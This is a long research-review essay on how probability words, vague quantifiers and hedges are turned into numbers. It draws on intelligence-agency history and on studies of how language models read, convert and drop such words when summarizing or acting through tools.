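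Several analysts who took part warned that percentages could convey more precision than the data, or an analyst's "hunch", could justify. Don Mathis, who wrote some of the notices, later said that percentages "did not always work well", because some analysts lacked training and the agency didn't consistently track whether their judgments were accurate.

The readers' replies don't show whether the analysts were right. About five in six readers didn't respond, and those who did may have been the keenest. Greater confidence is a benefit only if the percentages were accurate enough to justify it, and the agency couldn't know that without consistent tracking. Dropping the letters also removed the warning that a high percentage might rest on poor evidence.

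The practice lasted until at least August 1977 and probably about two years longer. Marchio found no document that explains why it ended, but Ellsworth left in January 1977 and Wilson seven months later. The next director, Eugene Tighe, had doubted that analysts could quantify uncertainty usefully. None of the 97 intelligence producers and users interviewed for a 1977 study mentioned the experiments with numerical scales as an example to follow. According to a 1978 government report, however, one group of Pentagon officials praised DIA's figures.

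Later experiments cast doubt on the traditional fear that numbers mislead decision makers. Jeffrey Friedman tested it on military officers at the Naval War College and found little to support it, according to Heard's (2019) review of his book *War and Chance*. Heard, a CIA officer writing under a pen name, thinks the book underrates how much politics and competing interests shape decisions, whatever form the probabilities take.

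### How exact figures and confident wording affect readers

In the experiments described earlier, Oppenheimer and colleagues found that people judge advisers more confident when their answers have more digits. The closest evidence for language models comes from *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), in which 304 people rated from 0 to 100 how likely a factual claim was to be true, or how much they agreed with an opinion. They then read an AI-written response and answered again.

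Detailed responses, with at least two statistics, two facts and two citations, moved people an estimated 3.7 points further towards the AI's position than sparse ones did. The design doesn't separate statistics from the other details or compare a precise figure with a round one, so it can't show whether "23%" persuades more than "about a quarter".

The same experiment gives clearer evidence about hedges. On average, people moved 10.6 points towards the AI's position after a response with hedges such as "might" or "I'm not sure", 15.6 after a plain statement, and 13.2 after a response with emphatic phrases such as "undoubtedly". A model that drops a hedge usually leaves a plain statement, which was the most persuasive style. But some of the hedges expressed the AI's doubts about its own answer, and readers may react differently to a source's doubts.

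*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people treat a plain statement as a sign that the model is certain. Nearly 90% of participants relied on answers with strongly confident wording. After about 20 rounds in which the wording was a reliable guide to whether an answer was right, most participants had learned when to rely on the answers.

People's confidence in a model's answers often exceeds the answers' accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues compared the two for several models in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). Readers' confidence matched accuracy much less closely than the models' own confidence did, and on multiple-choice questions readers mostly erred by overestimating the models. UC Irvine's account of the research (2025) notes that models don't automatically say how confident they are, so wrong answers can sound sure.

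Some of this trust may come from beliefs about machines. Across seven experiments, *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* found that people generally thought artificial agents were more confident than humans who performed equally well. The difference appeared for general knowledge questions but not for judging emotions. But in Zhang and Schwarz's price experiment, a precise number lost its extra influence when it came from a computer program. It is still unclear whether people trust an exact figure more or less when a language model produces it.

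AI advice can also make people less willing to admit they don't know something. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports an experiment in which access to advice cut "I don't know" responses from 44% to 3%. Accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, while confidence rose from 30% to 76%. The figures compare people with and without advice, so they don't show how much the wording of the advice mattered.

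Feedback can reduce misplaced trust. *Learning to Trust* (2026) fitted a mathematical model to people's reactions as they found out whether an AI's answers were right. When the AI was overconfident, people adjusted their general trust in it more after a wrong answer (a learning rate of 0.46) than after a right one (0.29). But someone who reads "75%" in a summary rarely gets such feedback. Even if the forecast comes true, they won't learn that the source said only "probably" unless they open it.

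### Whose judgment the number reports

The arguments for using numbers assume that the writer has a judgment to report, as a forecaster who gives 73% does. Most of these arguments fail when a model summarizing a source replaces "likely" with 73%, because the change attributes to the source's author a judgment that nobody made.

In the Bay of Pigs case, the chiefs should have written 30% instead of "a fair chance", because they had already agreed on about that figure. A model given only their report couldn't have recovered it. If the model had interpreted the phrase as Kennedy did, it would have given him a figure above 50% and attributed it to advisers who believed the chance was about 30%.

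The figure would also distort the forecaster's record. Suppose an author writes "likely" and means 60%, and a summary changes this to 73%. If the event doesn't happen, the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.53 instead of 0.36 (lower is better), and the author is blamed for a number they never gave. If it does happen, the score is 0.07 instead of 0.16, and the author gets undeserved credit.

Converting the word to a number also can't restore the accuracy lost in the rounding study, because the detail disappeared when the writer chose the word. Friedman and colleagues made the forecasts worse by replacing them with the midpoints of verbal bands, and a model does much the same when it turns "likely" into 67.5%, the midpoint of the directive's range. The researchers acknowledge that there is no reliable way to know whether "high confidence" means closer to 70% or 90%.

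Replacing a word with a number also does not correct a slanted message. If a sender knows that the chance of an event is 57% but exaggerates by calling it "probable", a model that changes the word to 75% turns the exaggeration into the kind of false figure the sender avoided giving.

The best argument for converting the word to a number anyway is that people who must act on a forecast need one. An insurer can't calculate an expected loss from "likely". Friedman and colleagues defend using the midpoint when a reader knows only that the probability lies somewhere in a range. That justifies the insurer's own calculation, or an estimate that the model labels as its own, but it doesn't justify writing in a summary that "the report gives a 67.5% chance".

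The model's estimate may reflect its opinion of the event as well as the author's choice of word. According to research reviewed in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, models' prior beliefs about a statement distort their readings of probability words much more than people's beliefs distort theirs.

When a source gives a number, a language model should keep it. A summary that turns a forecaster's 73% into "likely" discards information, as rounding does. When a user asks a model for its own forecast, a percentage is also easier to check than a word.

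Differing estimates can also be hard to summarize. Heard recounts that President Obama's advisers gave different estimates of the chance that Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Pakistan, and that Obama concluded the odds were "fifty-fifty". Friedman thinks the estimates pointed to about two-thirds. Giving only one of those figures would hide the advisers' disagreement, which their highest and lowest estimates would show.

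### Keeping the word and adding a range

A summary can also keep the source's word, add a range, and say where the range comes from, as in "likely (55–80% on the US directive's scale)". This preserves what the author wrote and helps readers who don't know the scale. If the summary doesn't name the scale, readers may think the analysts calculated 55–80% as a margin of error.

The evidence for adding a range is good. Mandel and Irwin describe experiments with the IPCC's vocabulary, including one in 24 countries and 17 languages, in which readers' interpretations were closer to the official meanings when the sentence included the numbers. In their own experiment, the range worked equally well with or without the word, so most of the benefit seems to come from the range.

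Keeping the word beside the number can mislead readers. Mandel and Irwin cite a study of side effects from a cancer treatment in which people overestimated the risk far more when they read "common" with "up to 1 in 10" than when they read the number alone. For a summarizer, though, the word comes from the source, and removing it would make the range look like the author's own figure.

Ranges don't prevent exaggeration either. In another part of Thaler and colleagues' experiment, senders chose between an exact percentage and a range 10 points wide. An incentive to persuade raised their use of ranges by 30 points, about as much as it raised the use of words. A published scale gives a writer less freedom because it fixes the ends of each range, though the writer still chooses the word.

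Warwick's Policymakers Lab recommends that experts report numbers alongside words. An expert who has measured an effect can do this, but a summarizer can do it only if the source gives the number or uses a known scale. The sales memo does neither. A summary could report how the analysts in Wark's survey interpreted "probably", but that describes how other people use the word. Unless the manager asks for an estimate, the summary should say that sales "will probably recover" and, if there is room, that the memo gives no figure.

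## How models read probability words as numbers

A model that turns "probably" into "75%" may or may not interpret the word much as people do. Researchers test this by giving a model a probability word, requiring a number from 0 to 100, and comparing the answer with the numbers people give for the same word.

Early language models did badly even on an easier version of this test. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (Sileo and Moens, 2022) described a scene and followed it with one of two sentences, such as "It is certain that a man takes a picture" or "It is unlikely that a man takes a picture". A model passed if it gave the more fitting sentence the better score. GPT-2 passed 45.6% of the time and RoBERTa 53.2%, compared with 50% for guessing and 89.5% for two human researchers. RoBERTa reached 84.4% after training on similar examples. Both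 models had under 130 million weights, so their scores are of historical interest only.

### Eleven words and nineteen models

Recent models do much better. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (August 2026), a study from Temple University and the University of Pittsburgh, tested 19 models, from small open ones such as Llama 3 (8B) to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. It gave them 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", and compared their answers with Mosteller and Youtz's averages for people.

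The prompt contained a probability word but no event, so a model's estimate of an event's likelihood could not affect its answer. The prompt defined 0 as "will not happen", 50 as a coin flip and 100 as "will happen", because some models had reversed the scale in early trials. Each model gave ten answers per word, each a whole number.

The models ranked the words in the same order as people, and they agreed almost perfectly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the other words, they tended to give higher numbers than people. This shift may be larger for negative words such as "unlikely", by about 2 points on average, but the researchers consider that difference only suggestive. The difference was 0.9 points or less for half the models.

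Models and people differed most on "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people. The models also disagreed with each other most on this word. But 37 is a poor target, because few people choose a number near it and many choose 50. The prompt itself mentions 50, which may also have led to some answers of 50.

### Opposite words

If "likely" and "unlikely" were mirror images, a reader who put "likely" at 80 would put "unlikely" at 20. The researchers measured departures from this symmetry with a complementarity gap,

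*D* = μ(likely) + μ(unlikely) − 100,

where μ is the average number for a word. The mirror-image reader has a gap of 80 + 20 − 100 = 0. A reader who puts "likely" at 70 and "unlikely" at 15 has a gap of −15. For that reader, "unlikely" is the stronger word, since it lies 35 points from the middle of the scale and "likely" only 20.

| Pair | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible / certain | −0.1 | −2 |
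| Very unlikely / very likely | −4.3 | −7 |
| Improbable / probable | −8.8 | −16 |
| Unlikely / likely | −4.3 | −15 |

The models' gaps are closer to zero because the models gave higher numbers than people did to both words in a pair, which raises the sum. Averages of 74 for "likely" and 22 for "unlikely" would add up to 96, a gap of −4. Models therefore treat opposites more symmetrically than people do. If a source calls side effects "unlikely" and a model converts this to 22%, a reader who takes "unlikely" to mean 15% will find the figure more worrying than the word.

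The standard deviation across models was 5.4 points for the "unlikely" and "likely" pair. The gap also can't show which of the two words a model reads differently from people.

### Asking for reasons

In another version of the test, the researchers asked for a number and a three- or four-sentence reason. Most models then varied less between attempts but differed more from each other, and the upward shift remained.

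A plausible explanation is that having to justify an answer makes a model settle on one interpretation of the word, but gives different models no reason to settle on the same one. Suppose two models each give answers from 5 to 15 for "very unlikely". If one then always answers 5 and the other always answers 15, each has become more consistent, but their averages, which were about the same, are now 10 points apart.

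The experiment doesn't show that reasoning caused the change. The prompt listed the number before the reason, so a model that answered in that order could have reasoned before giving its number only if it did so privately.

Asking for reasons also made some answers less stable. GPT-5.4 nano usually put "impossible" near zero, but sometimes chose 50% because it had no context, and at least once argued for 90%. GPT-OSS-20B gave "almost certain" a 1 after estimating how often someone would type the exact text of the prompt. Several larger models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, varied more on "possible", perhaps because their reasoning led them to different meanings of the word on different attempts.

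The reason a model gives for choosing a figure is weak evidence that the figure is right. For example, a model might write in a summary that "very unlikely" means 5% because the phrase suggests a small but real chance. That reason would support 10% equally well.

### From number to word and back

A model might read probability words sensibly but use them differently when it writes. To check this, the researchers gave each model a random number from 0 to 100 and asked for a word or short phrase to describe it. In a separate query, they asked the same model what number that phrase meant. They repeated this round trip 150 times for each model. If a model describes 62 as "likely" and then reads "likely" as 70, its round-trip error is 8 points.

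Some error is unavoidable when a model has a small vocabulary. If it can return only *k* different numbers, the best it can do is divide the scale into *k* equal bands and answer with the middle of each. Each band is 100/*k* points wide, and a random number in it lies a quarter of that width from the middle on average, so the smallest possible average error is

25/*k*.

A model that always answers 50 has *k* = 1 and an average error of 25 points. GPT-5.5 returned 15 different numbers, so its lowest possible average error was 1.7 points, and its actual average error was 4.5.

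Claude Opus 4.5 had an average error of 6.6 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, had 15.0. Qwen 14B, GPT-5.4 nano, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 (8B) had errors between 26 and 28 points, worse than if they had answered 50 every time. Of these four, only Mistral 7B was clearly no better than chance in a statistical test that compared each model's answers with random reshufflings of them, though Llama 3 was borderline.

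Larger models were usually more consistent than smaller ones from the same family. GPT-5 had an error of 4.6, GPT-5.4 mini 9.0 and GPT-5.4 nano 26.8. Some small models were also erratic in their wording. When Gemma 4 (8B) was given the same number five times, it used about three different phrases on average, while GPT-5.4 nearly always used the same one.

A model can have a low round-trip error and still use probability words differently from people. For example, a model that described 20% as "likely" and read "likely" as 20% would have no round-trip error.

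The test resembles what can happen when several AI systems handle a document in turn. One might summarize a forecast of 62% as "likely", and another might then convert "likely" to "70%" in a table. Each step looks reasonable, but the table contains an exact figure that the forecaster never gave. The experiment used the same model for both steps, so errors between different models could be larger.

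### Words in sentences, in English and in Chinese

*An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024; published in *npj Complexity*, 2026) tested 17 probability phrases in statements about particular events, which is where people usually meet them. One prompt gave the statement "They will probably launch before us" and asked for the probability that they would. The researchers compared the models' answers with a survey of 123 people.

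A 2024 preprint tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two small Llama 2 models and ERNIE-4.0, which Baidu trained mainly on Chinese text. GPT-4's median answers matched people's for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even", but differed by 15 points for "likely" and by 10 for "probable" and "unlikely". *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (Kejriwal, 2026) gives the example of a model that uses "likely" for 80% while a reader takes it to mean about 65%.

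GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11 phrases and GPT-4 on 12. The university's account of the published version, Ballon's *When “Probably” Isn’t Enough*, reports 13 mismatched phrases. GPT-3.5 was generally closer to people than the more capable GPT-4. All five models are now old. The question asked for the model's own view of the launch, so some of the differences may reflect its beliefs about the event.

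The researchers also tried sentences about a man or a woman, such as "She probably takes the bus to work". Answers varied less than for the other sentences, and for some phrases every answer was the same. Kejriwal writes that changing "he" to "she" often made estimates more rigid, but the preprint reports almost no difference between the two. Ballon attributes the lower variation to any gendered pronoun.

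Even that explanation is doubtful, because the preprint's gendered sentences all described personal habits, such as reading before bed, while the neutral ones covered topics as different as film festivals and military airfields. Answers for the gendered sentences may have varied less because those sentences were more alike. To isolate the pronoun's effect, the researchers would have needed to test each sentence with "they", "he" and "she".

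Changing the language had a clearer effect on some phrases. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 read the sentences in Chinese, their median answers for "highly likely" moved by 10 points. For "we doubt", GPT-3.5's median moved by 65 points and GPT-4's by 40. Translation may explain part of this, since the common Chinese verb *huáiyí* can mean "suspect that something is true" as well as "doubt". ERNIE-4.0's answers also differed most from people's on "we doubt".

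The results from Tang and colleagues show that a model may convert the same forecast to a different percentage after translation. The researchers describe the overall effect of switching to Chinese as minor in one passage and significant in another. Their survey used English phrases, so the results can't show whether the models misread Chinese or followed its ordinary usage.

### Against an official scale

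Most probability words have no correct number to compare a model's answer with. Words for how common a drug's side effects are are an exception, because the European Commission publishes ranges for the terms used on drug labels. In March 2025, Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker asked four chatbots what such terms meant, phrasing the question as a patient might (*Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, 2025).

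When the chatbots could answer freely, most of them rarely gave a number. ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 gave none in about 93% of their answers, Grok 2.0 in 76% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 31%. They were even less likely to give one when the patient sounded anxious or the condition was serious. The researchers then added an instruction that required a single probability, which produced these averages:

| Term | Official range | Laypeople | ChatGPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Grok 2.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
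|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.01–0.1% | 10% | 4.9% | 6.0% | 1.6% | 4.2% |
| Uncommon | 0.1–1% | 18% | 10.6% | 12.0% | 9.5% | 15.0% |
| Common | 1–10% | 59% | 38.5% | 65.5% | 24.5% | 16.5% |
| Very common | 10% or more | 60% | 67.2% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% |

Every model's average was above the official ranges for "rare", "uncommon" and "common". Even the lowest average for "rare", Grok's 1.6%, was 16 times the official maximum. All four averages for "very common" were within the official range, but that range includes everything from 10% up. "Rare" on a label would justify converting the word to 0.01–0.1%, but the models gave figures closer to its ordinary meaning.

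The models also differed from each other. Claude read "common" as 16.5%, and Gemini read it as 65.5%. People's average estimates vary widely too, from 34% to 71% across the studies that Andreadis and colleagues reviewed.

The four chatbots didn't show the upward shift seen in the 19-model test. They averaged 69% for "likely", compared with 72% for laypeople, and 30% for "possible", compared with 43%. Their complementarity gap for "unlikely" and "likely" was 19 + 69 − 100 = −12, about the same as the laypeople's −10. The lack of an upward shift could be because the chatbots were older than most of the 19 models or because the questions were about medical risks. Either way, how far a model's readings differ from people's in one setting doesn't reliably predict how far they will differ in another.

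### Choosing a word for a known probability

Models also have to turn numbers into words, such as when a report gives a 15% risk and the user wants plain language. Tang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on this. In one example, they listed the heights of 20 specimens and asked how likely another specimen was to be below 99. Twelve of the 20 were below 99, which suggests a probability of about 60%. GPT-4 had to choose one of five phrases, from "almost certainly" to "almost certainly not". It did better than random guessing, but it often kept the same phrase when the probability changed. Asking it to reason step by step clearly improved only one of four measures of consistency.

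Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, ran a larger test with nine models. They imagined a forecasting program that makes many slightly different estimates of the same risk, such as 8%, 6% and 12%. The centre of these estimates represents how likely the event is, and their spread how uncertain the forecast is. They created 100 combinations of centre and spread and drew 100 estimates from each.

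Each model received the estimates in a scenario, such as a flood forecast, a cancer diagnosis or a restaurant recommendation. It then chose one of seven likelihood terms, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven certainty terms, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain".

Six of the nine models were fairly consistent in their choice of likelihood terms, scoring above 0.8 on a scale where 1 means always choosing the same term for the same input, and GPT-5.4 scored 1.00. The researchers also scored whether stronger terms went with higher probabilities, and reduced the score if a model left some terms unused. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 and the two Qwen3 models 0.78 and 0.70, but the rest scored between 0.18 and 0.57. A model can be very consistent and still choose badly, as DeepSeek-R1 (7B) did, scoring 0.96 for consistency but 0.18 for matching terms to probabilities.

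Every model except DeepSeek-R1 (7B) did worse on uncertainty than on likelihood. None scored above 0.40 on uncertainty, and they mostly chose middling terms such as "somewhat certain" whatever the spread. Giving them the centre and a measure of the spread directly didn't help, which suggests they had trouble choosing words rather than working out the statistics.

The low uncertainty scores are partly due to the test's design. A model that used only two of the seven terms could score at most log 2 / log 7, or about 0.36, even if it always put them in the right order. Even the widest set of estimates came from a distribution with a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, so a sensible person might also have avoided "completely uncertain". When the researchers measured spread differently, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57, still well below its score for likelihood.

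They also compared the likelihood terms with published ranges, including the IPCC's. Measured from the middle of each term's range, GPT-5.4's choices were off by 8 points on average, while most of the other models were off by 24 to 41 points. The ranges are wide, so even a correct choice can be several points from the middle. All nine models tended to choose terms that overstated the likelihood.

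A probability word can also mean something different when a model uses it about its own answers. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calculated which number for each phrase best predicted whether GPT-4o's answers to science questions were right. "Very likely" came out at about 36%, although people take it to mean about 85%. "Likely" came out at 0%, probably because there were too few examples. These numbers describe GPT-4o's accuracy when it used the phrases, so they are no basis for converting an author's "very likely" to 36%.

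### What one number leaves out

Even if a model matched the human average for every word, its numbers would still be more precise than the words they replaced. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, represent each phrase as a probability distribution instead of a single number. For "maybe", they suggest a curve centred on 50%. If *p* is the probability as a fraction between 0 and 1, the height of the curve is

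*f*(*p*) = 6*p*(1 − *p*).

Unlike the membership functions described earlier, this curve has a total area of 1, so the area over any range gives the share of the meaning that falls there. Only about 15% of the area lies between 45% and 55%, and about 31% lies below 25% or above 75%. A model that replaces "maybe" with "50%" gets the centre right but loses the spread around it.

Asking the model repeatedly doesn't recover the missing range. In the 19-model test, several of the larger models gave nearly the same answer each time for almost every word. In Jackson and colleagues' main set of questions, Gemini 2.0 answered exactly 20% for "unlikely" every time. Ten identical answers show that the model is consistent, but they don't show how precisely the source's author was thinking.

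## How models turn words of amount and degree into numbers

Probability words refer to the same scale, from 0 to 100%, but words such as "many", "several" and "slightly" have no common scale, so a reader must first work out what numbers are plausible. Wong, Grand and colleagues (2023), in *From Word Models to World Models*, contrast many mugs on a table with many grains of sand. A dozen mugs might be many, but a dozen grains of sand would be hard to see.

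What counts as "many" also depends on expectations. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2025), in *VAQUUM*, point out that 20 toddlers might seem like many, but 20 people at a conference probably wouldn't. What the listener knows about the subject can also change the reading. "Sally has many mugs" suggests a full cupboard, unless the listener knows that Sally is a porcelain wholesaler with thousands in a warehouse.

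Linguists express this dependence as a threshold. In the standard definition that Montero, Moskvina and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models*, use, "many stores lost money" is true if

number of stores that lost money > *n*,

where *n* is whatever counts as a large number in that context. "Most" has a fixed threshold, because it requires more stores that lost money than stores that didn't. If a source says that most of a company's 40 stores lost money, a summary can therefore say "at least 21". "Many of the 40 stores" supports no such figure. "Slightly" depends on context as well, since a slight rise in a patient's temperature might be half a degree, and a slight rise in a city's population might be thousands of people.

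### What people and models call "many" and "most"

For *VAQUUM*, 203 English speakers rated how accurately statements such as "There are many apples in the image" described photographs of 2 to 100 objects. Ratings for "many" and "a lot of" rose almost identically as the number of objects increased, while those for "few" and "a few" fell. The objects' usual size and the share of the picture they filled had smaller effects. Together with the choice of word, these factors explained less than half the variation in the 20,300 ratings.

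The researchers then tested five fairly small models that can process images. They measured the probability each model assigned to the statements as descriptions of a picture. Two LLaVA models followed the human pattern, assigning "many" a higher probability as the number of objects rose. When the researchers instead asked for an accuracy rating from 0 to 100, most answers were at or near the ends of the scale, and the LLaVA models rated "some" as accurate for almost any number of objects. The ratings were unrelated to the probabilities from the first test. A model's rating of how well "many" fits is therefore weak evidence of when it would write "many".

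Montero and colleagues compared 240 people with five models in six languages. Each picture contained 100 squares and circles, and participants chose "a few", "some", "many" or "most" to describe the squares, then estimated their proportion. People most often used "most" when they put the proportion at 91–100%. For o4-mini and GLM-4.6V, two models trained to reason before answering, the most common range was between 51% and 70%. The middle half of people's estimates for "many" ran from 40% to 80%, compared with 30% to 50% for these two models.

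The human figure for "most" is probably too high for ordinary text, because participants couldn't choose "nearly all", which left "most" as the strongest word available for a picture with 95 squares. GPT-4o used "most" across almost the whole range of proportions, including many below half, where the word is false by definition. These experiments went from pictures to words, so they don't directly show what percentage a model would substitute for "most" in a document.

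### One answer from a range of readings

Wong, Grand and colleagues tested the step from words to numbers, using a model that is now old. They had it translate descriptions of objects on a table into computer code. The model turned "only a few" into a count of at most 3, without any example of how to treat the phrase. The limit is exact, but it allows several counts, so the code keeps some of the phrase's vagueness.

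When the researchers raised the temperature setting, which makes a model's choice of words more random, "most" sometimes became "more than half" and sometimes "more than 80%". A user who saw only one translation would not have known about the other.

Repeated sampling reveals less of this range in some recent models. *CogGym* compared the variation in answers between people with the variation between runs of the same model, across many kinds of reasoning task. GPT-5.2 showed 72% of the human variation, Gemini 3.1 Pro 38% and Claude Opus only 10%. Asking a model to predict the distribution of people's answers worked better. On text tasks, Gemini's typical distance from the human distribution was 0.11 with this method and 0.29 with repeated sampling, where 0 is a perfect match. The same limit probably applies to "several" and "most", though these tasks weren't specifically about vague words.

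### Ten degree words in a tool call

In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) tested what happens when a model must act on a degree word. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to divide architects' working time among three activities, with shares adding up to 100%. It could change the shares only through a tool call, a structured command that contains numbers. A program then calculated the simulated financial effect of the new shares.

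In the first part of the experiment, the model read "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation", or the same sentence with one of nine other words in place of "slightly". Tabach ran each version 30 times at temperature 0, which makes answers as consistent as possible. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all gave a median share of 0.50, or half of the architects' time. "Moderately" gave 0.45. The five stronger words gave 0.60, 0.65 or 0.70, and "drastically" and "dramatically" both gave the highest figure.

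The ten words produced five median values, in roughly the expected order. Tabach suggests that the model may have read "moderately" as advice to keep the share moderate. In control runs that asked for an exact share, the model set that share, so it could use the tool correctly.

The prompt didn't say how much time the architects already spent on innovation, and "slightly more" can't be converted into a percentage without that starting point. If they had spent 10%, the model's figure would have been a fivefold increase.

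In the second part, the prompt supplied the missing figure, one of ten current shares from 0% to 89%, and asked for an increase. Tabach measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of the variation in the new shares each factor could explain by itself. The starting share scored 0.782 and the word only 0.079.

Some of that difference is arithmetic, because any increase from 75% must end above 75%. Even a model that always added 5 points for "slightly" and 20 for "drastically" would give much higher results from higher starting shares. The gap between stronger and weaker words is better evidence. It was about 40 points when the starting share was 0% or 5%, 5 points at 50%, and zero at 75%, where all ten words gave 80%. The model could still have distinguished them, for example by choosing 77% for "slightly" and 95% for "drastically".

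At 89%, the choice of word affected whether the model acted at all. It made small increases for "moderately" and the four weaker words. For "considerably", "substantially" and "significantly", it never used the tool, and usually replied that the shares had to add up to 100%. It acted on "dramatically" only once in 30 runs, but on "drastically" 28 times, with a median share of 91.2%. A user who thinks the two words are synonyms would have no reason to expect this difference.

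The starting figure may also have affected how precise the answers were. Round starting shares tended to lead to round answers, while shares such as 18% or 53% led to increases such as 16.4 or 9.4 points. Tabach noticed this pattern by eye and calls it preliminary. If it holds up, a model may copy the precision of a nearby number into its reading of a vague word.

Tabach repeated the experiment at a temperature of 0.7, for a total of 6,620 runs. Individual answers varied more, but the main patterns remained. The results cover only one small model, one artificial task and requests for increases. Tabach chose the words and their order without testing them on people, who might also treat "slightly" and "somewhat" alike. The experiment also had no prompt that asked for "more time" without a degree word, so 0.50 could be the model's default response to any request for more time.

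### "About 50" and "nearly half"

Approximators are words such as "about", "nearly" and "over" that make a number less exact, and they differ in which values they allow. "About half" allows values on both sides of 50%, but "nearly half" allows only values below it. A summary that changes "nearly half" to "50%" therefore contradicts the source, while one that changes it to "48%" gives a figure that is possible but that the source doesn't support.

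Few measurements exist of how often language models drop or change approximators such as "about". The nearest evidence comes from *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models*, mentioned earlier, which found that models interpret round prices such as "$50" too exactly. The models' estimates of what kettles, watches and laptops usually cost closely matched people's, but the models seemed not to reason from these estimates when interpreting the speaker. Showing Gemini 1.5 Pro a worked example of such reasoning raised the correlation between its interpretations and people's from 0.37 to 0.60. It is unknown how the models would have interpreted "about $50".

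### "A few weeks ago" as a date

Vague times cause trouble when a model enters them in a database that stores exact ones. *PMOA-TTS* (Noroozizadeh, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) used language models to convert 124,699 published medical case reports into timelines with over 5.6 million events. Each event has a time in hours, counted from the patient's admission to hospital. An example in the prompt converts "four weeks ago" to −672. The arithmetic is right, but a doctor who writes "four weeks ago" rarely means a time exact to the hour.

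In one report, a man had been on treatment "for 2 months before admission". Human annotators entered −1461 hours and the model DeepSeek-R1 entered −1464. Both figures are far more exact than the phrase, which could easily be off by a week. If a report gives no time for an event, the prompt instructs the model to approximate one from medical knowledge and nearby events, and the resulting number doesn't show that it is an estimate.

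The timelines put over 90% of comparable pairs of events in the right order, so they may work well for questions about sequence, but treating the hours as measurements is riskier.

Scoring methods can also hide false precision. In *Leveraging Generative Large Language Models for Temporal Relation Extraction*, Bannour, Assié and colleagues (2026) had models find dates in French clinical notes and convert them to a year, month and day, using the report date to resolve phrases such as "three weeks ago". They scored the conversions only on whether they exactly matched a reference date. A model that turned a loose phrase into the same arbitrary day as the reference would be scored as correct.

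In *TRAVELER*, Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues (2025) measured vague times more directly, but with questions rather than date entry. They surveyed 50 people about each of seven household activities to learn when "just", "recently", "some time ago" and "long time ago" applied. They then gave four models lists of dated events and asked questions such as "Did Tom eat risotto in the kitchen a long time ago?"

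If *p* is how well the phrase fits each matching event, from 0 to 1, a "yes" scored

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…

Suppose Tom ate risotto two hours ago and a week ago. "A long time ago" has a fit of 0 for the first meal and 0.75 for the second, so "yes" scores 1 − (1 × 0.25) = 0.75.

The models averaged 26–45% on vague questions and 75–92% on questions with explicit dates. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because even the best answer to the risotto question scores only 75%. The models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, are also old. The survey method is still useful because it treats a vague time expression as fitting some times better than others. *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials* (2025), by the same researchers, turns survey answers like these into probability curves that depend on the type of event.

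Databases can also store vague times without an invented day. The annotators for *Temporal information extraction from mental health records* recorded dates to the day, month or year, depending on the text, and gave "in the past" its own code. In *CliniCIRCA* (2026), a model labels each date as exact, approximate, before admission or indeterminate. But its "approximate" label covers any date worked out from a relative expression, so "two days before admission" and "a few weeks ago" could get the same label.

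*On the Creation of Object-Centric Event Logs from Patient Journeys* (2026) stores a date range along with its precision, so "by early 2023" becomes January to March 2023, precise to the month. This is much better than a single day, but it still adds a start date the source doesn't give. "By early 2023" means no later than early 2023, so the event could have happened in 2022.

### Reporting a vague word and acting on one

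Summaries, translations and medical timelines report what a source says, so a model writing one can usually keep "several" or "a few weeks ago", unless a form has a required field that accepts only a number. If readers may not know what "many" refers to, the model can add context from the source, as in "many of the 40 stores".

An action often needs an exact value. If a manager tells an AI agent to "slightly increase" an advertising budget, the agent has to enter a specific amount in the payment system. It should first look up the current budget, which Claude Haiku didn't have in the first part of Tabach's experiment. The agent can then choose a figure and tell the manager, for example, "I raised the weekly budget from $2,000 to $2,100," so the manager can correct it if they wanted a larger increase. The agent should ask before acting if a wrong guess would be expensive or hard to reverse,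 such as when changing a drug dose.

Stating the chosen figure would also have exposed the problem at 75% in Tabach's experiment. A user who asked for a drastic increase and read "raised from 75% to 80%" would have seen that the increase was smaller than requested.

The agent's records should separate what the manager requested from what the agent chose. The agent chose the exact figure of $2,100, but the manager asked only for a slight increase. A later summary stating that the manager requested an extra $100 a week would attribute the agent's figure to the manager.

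## How hedges disappear when models rewrite and summarize

A summary can keep every number in its source and still sound more certain than the source, because writers often express doubt in one or two words that are easy to drop. Belem and colleagues, who described the radiology paraphrase that lost the word "possibly", collected many such changes from five language models.

### Edits that raise certainty

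In the simplest case, the model deletes the hedge. In one example, researchers wrote that the happiness of having a child "may be strongest when the event is first experienced". Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite paraphrased this as "is strongest during the first experience", which states the conjecture as fact.

A model can also choose a stronger verb, such as replacing "suggests", which means that the evidence points one way, with "shows", which means that it settles the matter. One team wrote that its studies "provide evidence that" growth factors can make amputation wounds regenerate. When Belem and colleagues asked for a newspaper version, GPT-5.4 nano kept "provide evidence that", but Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote "Scientists have discovered that", which implies that the claim is true.

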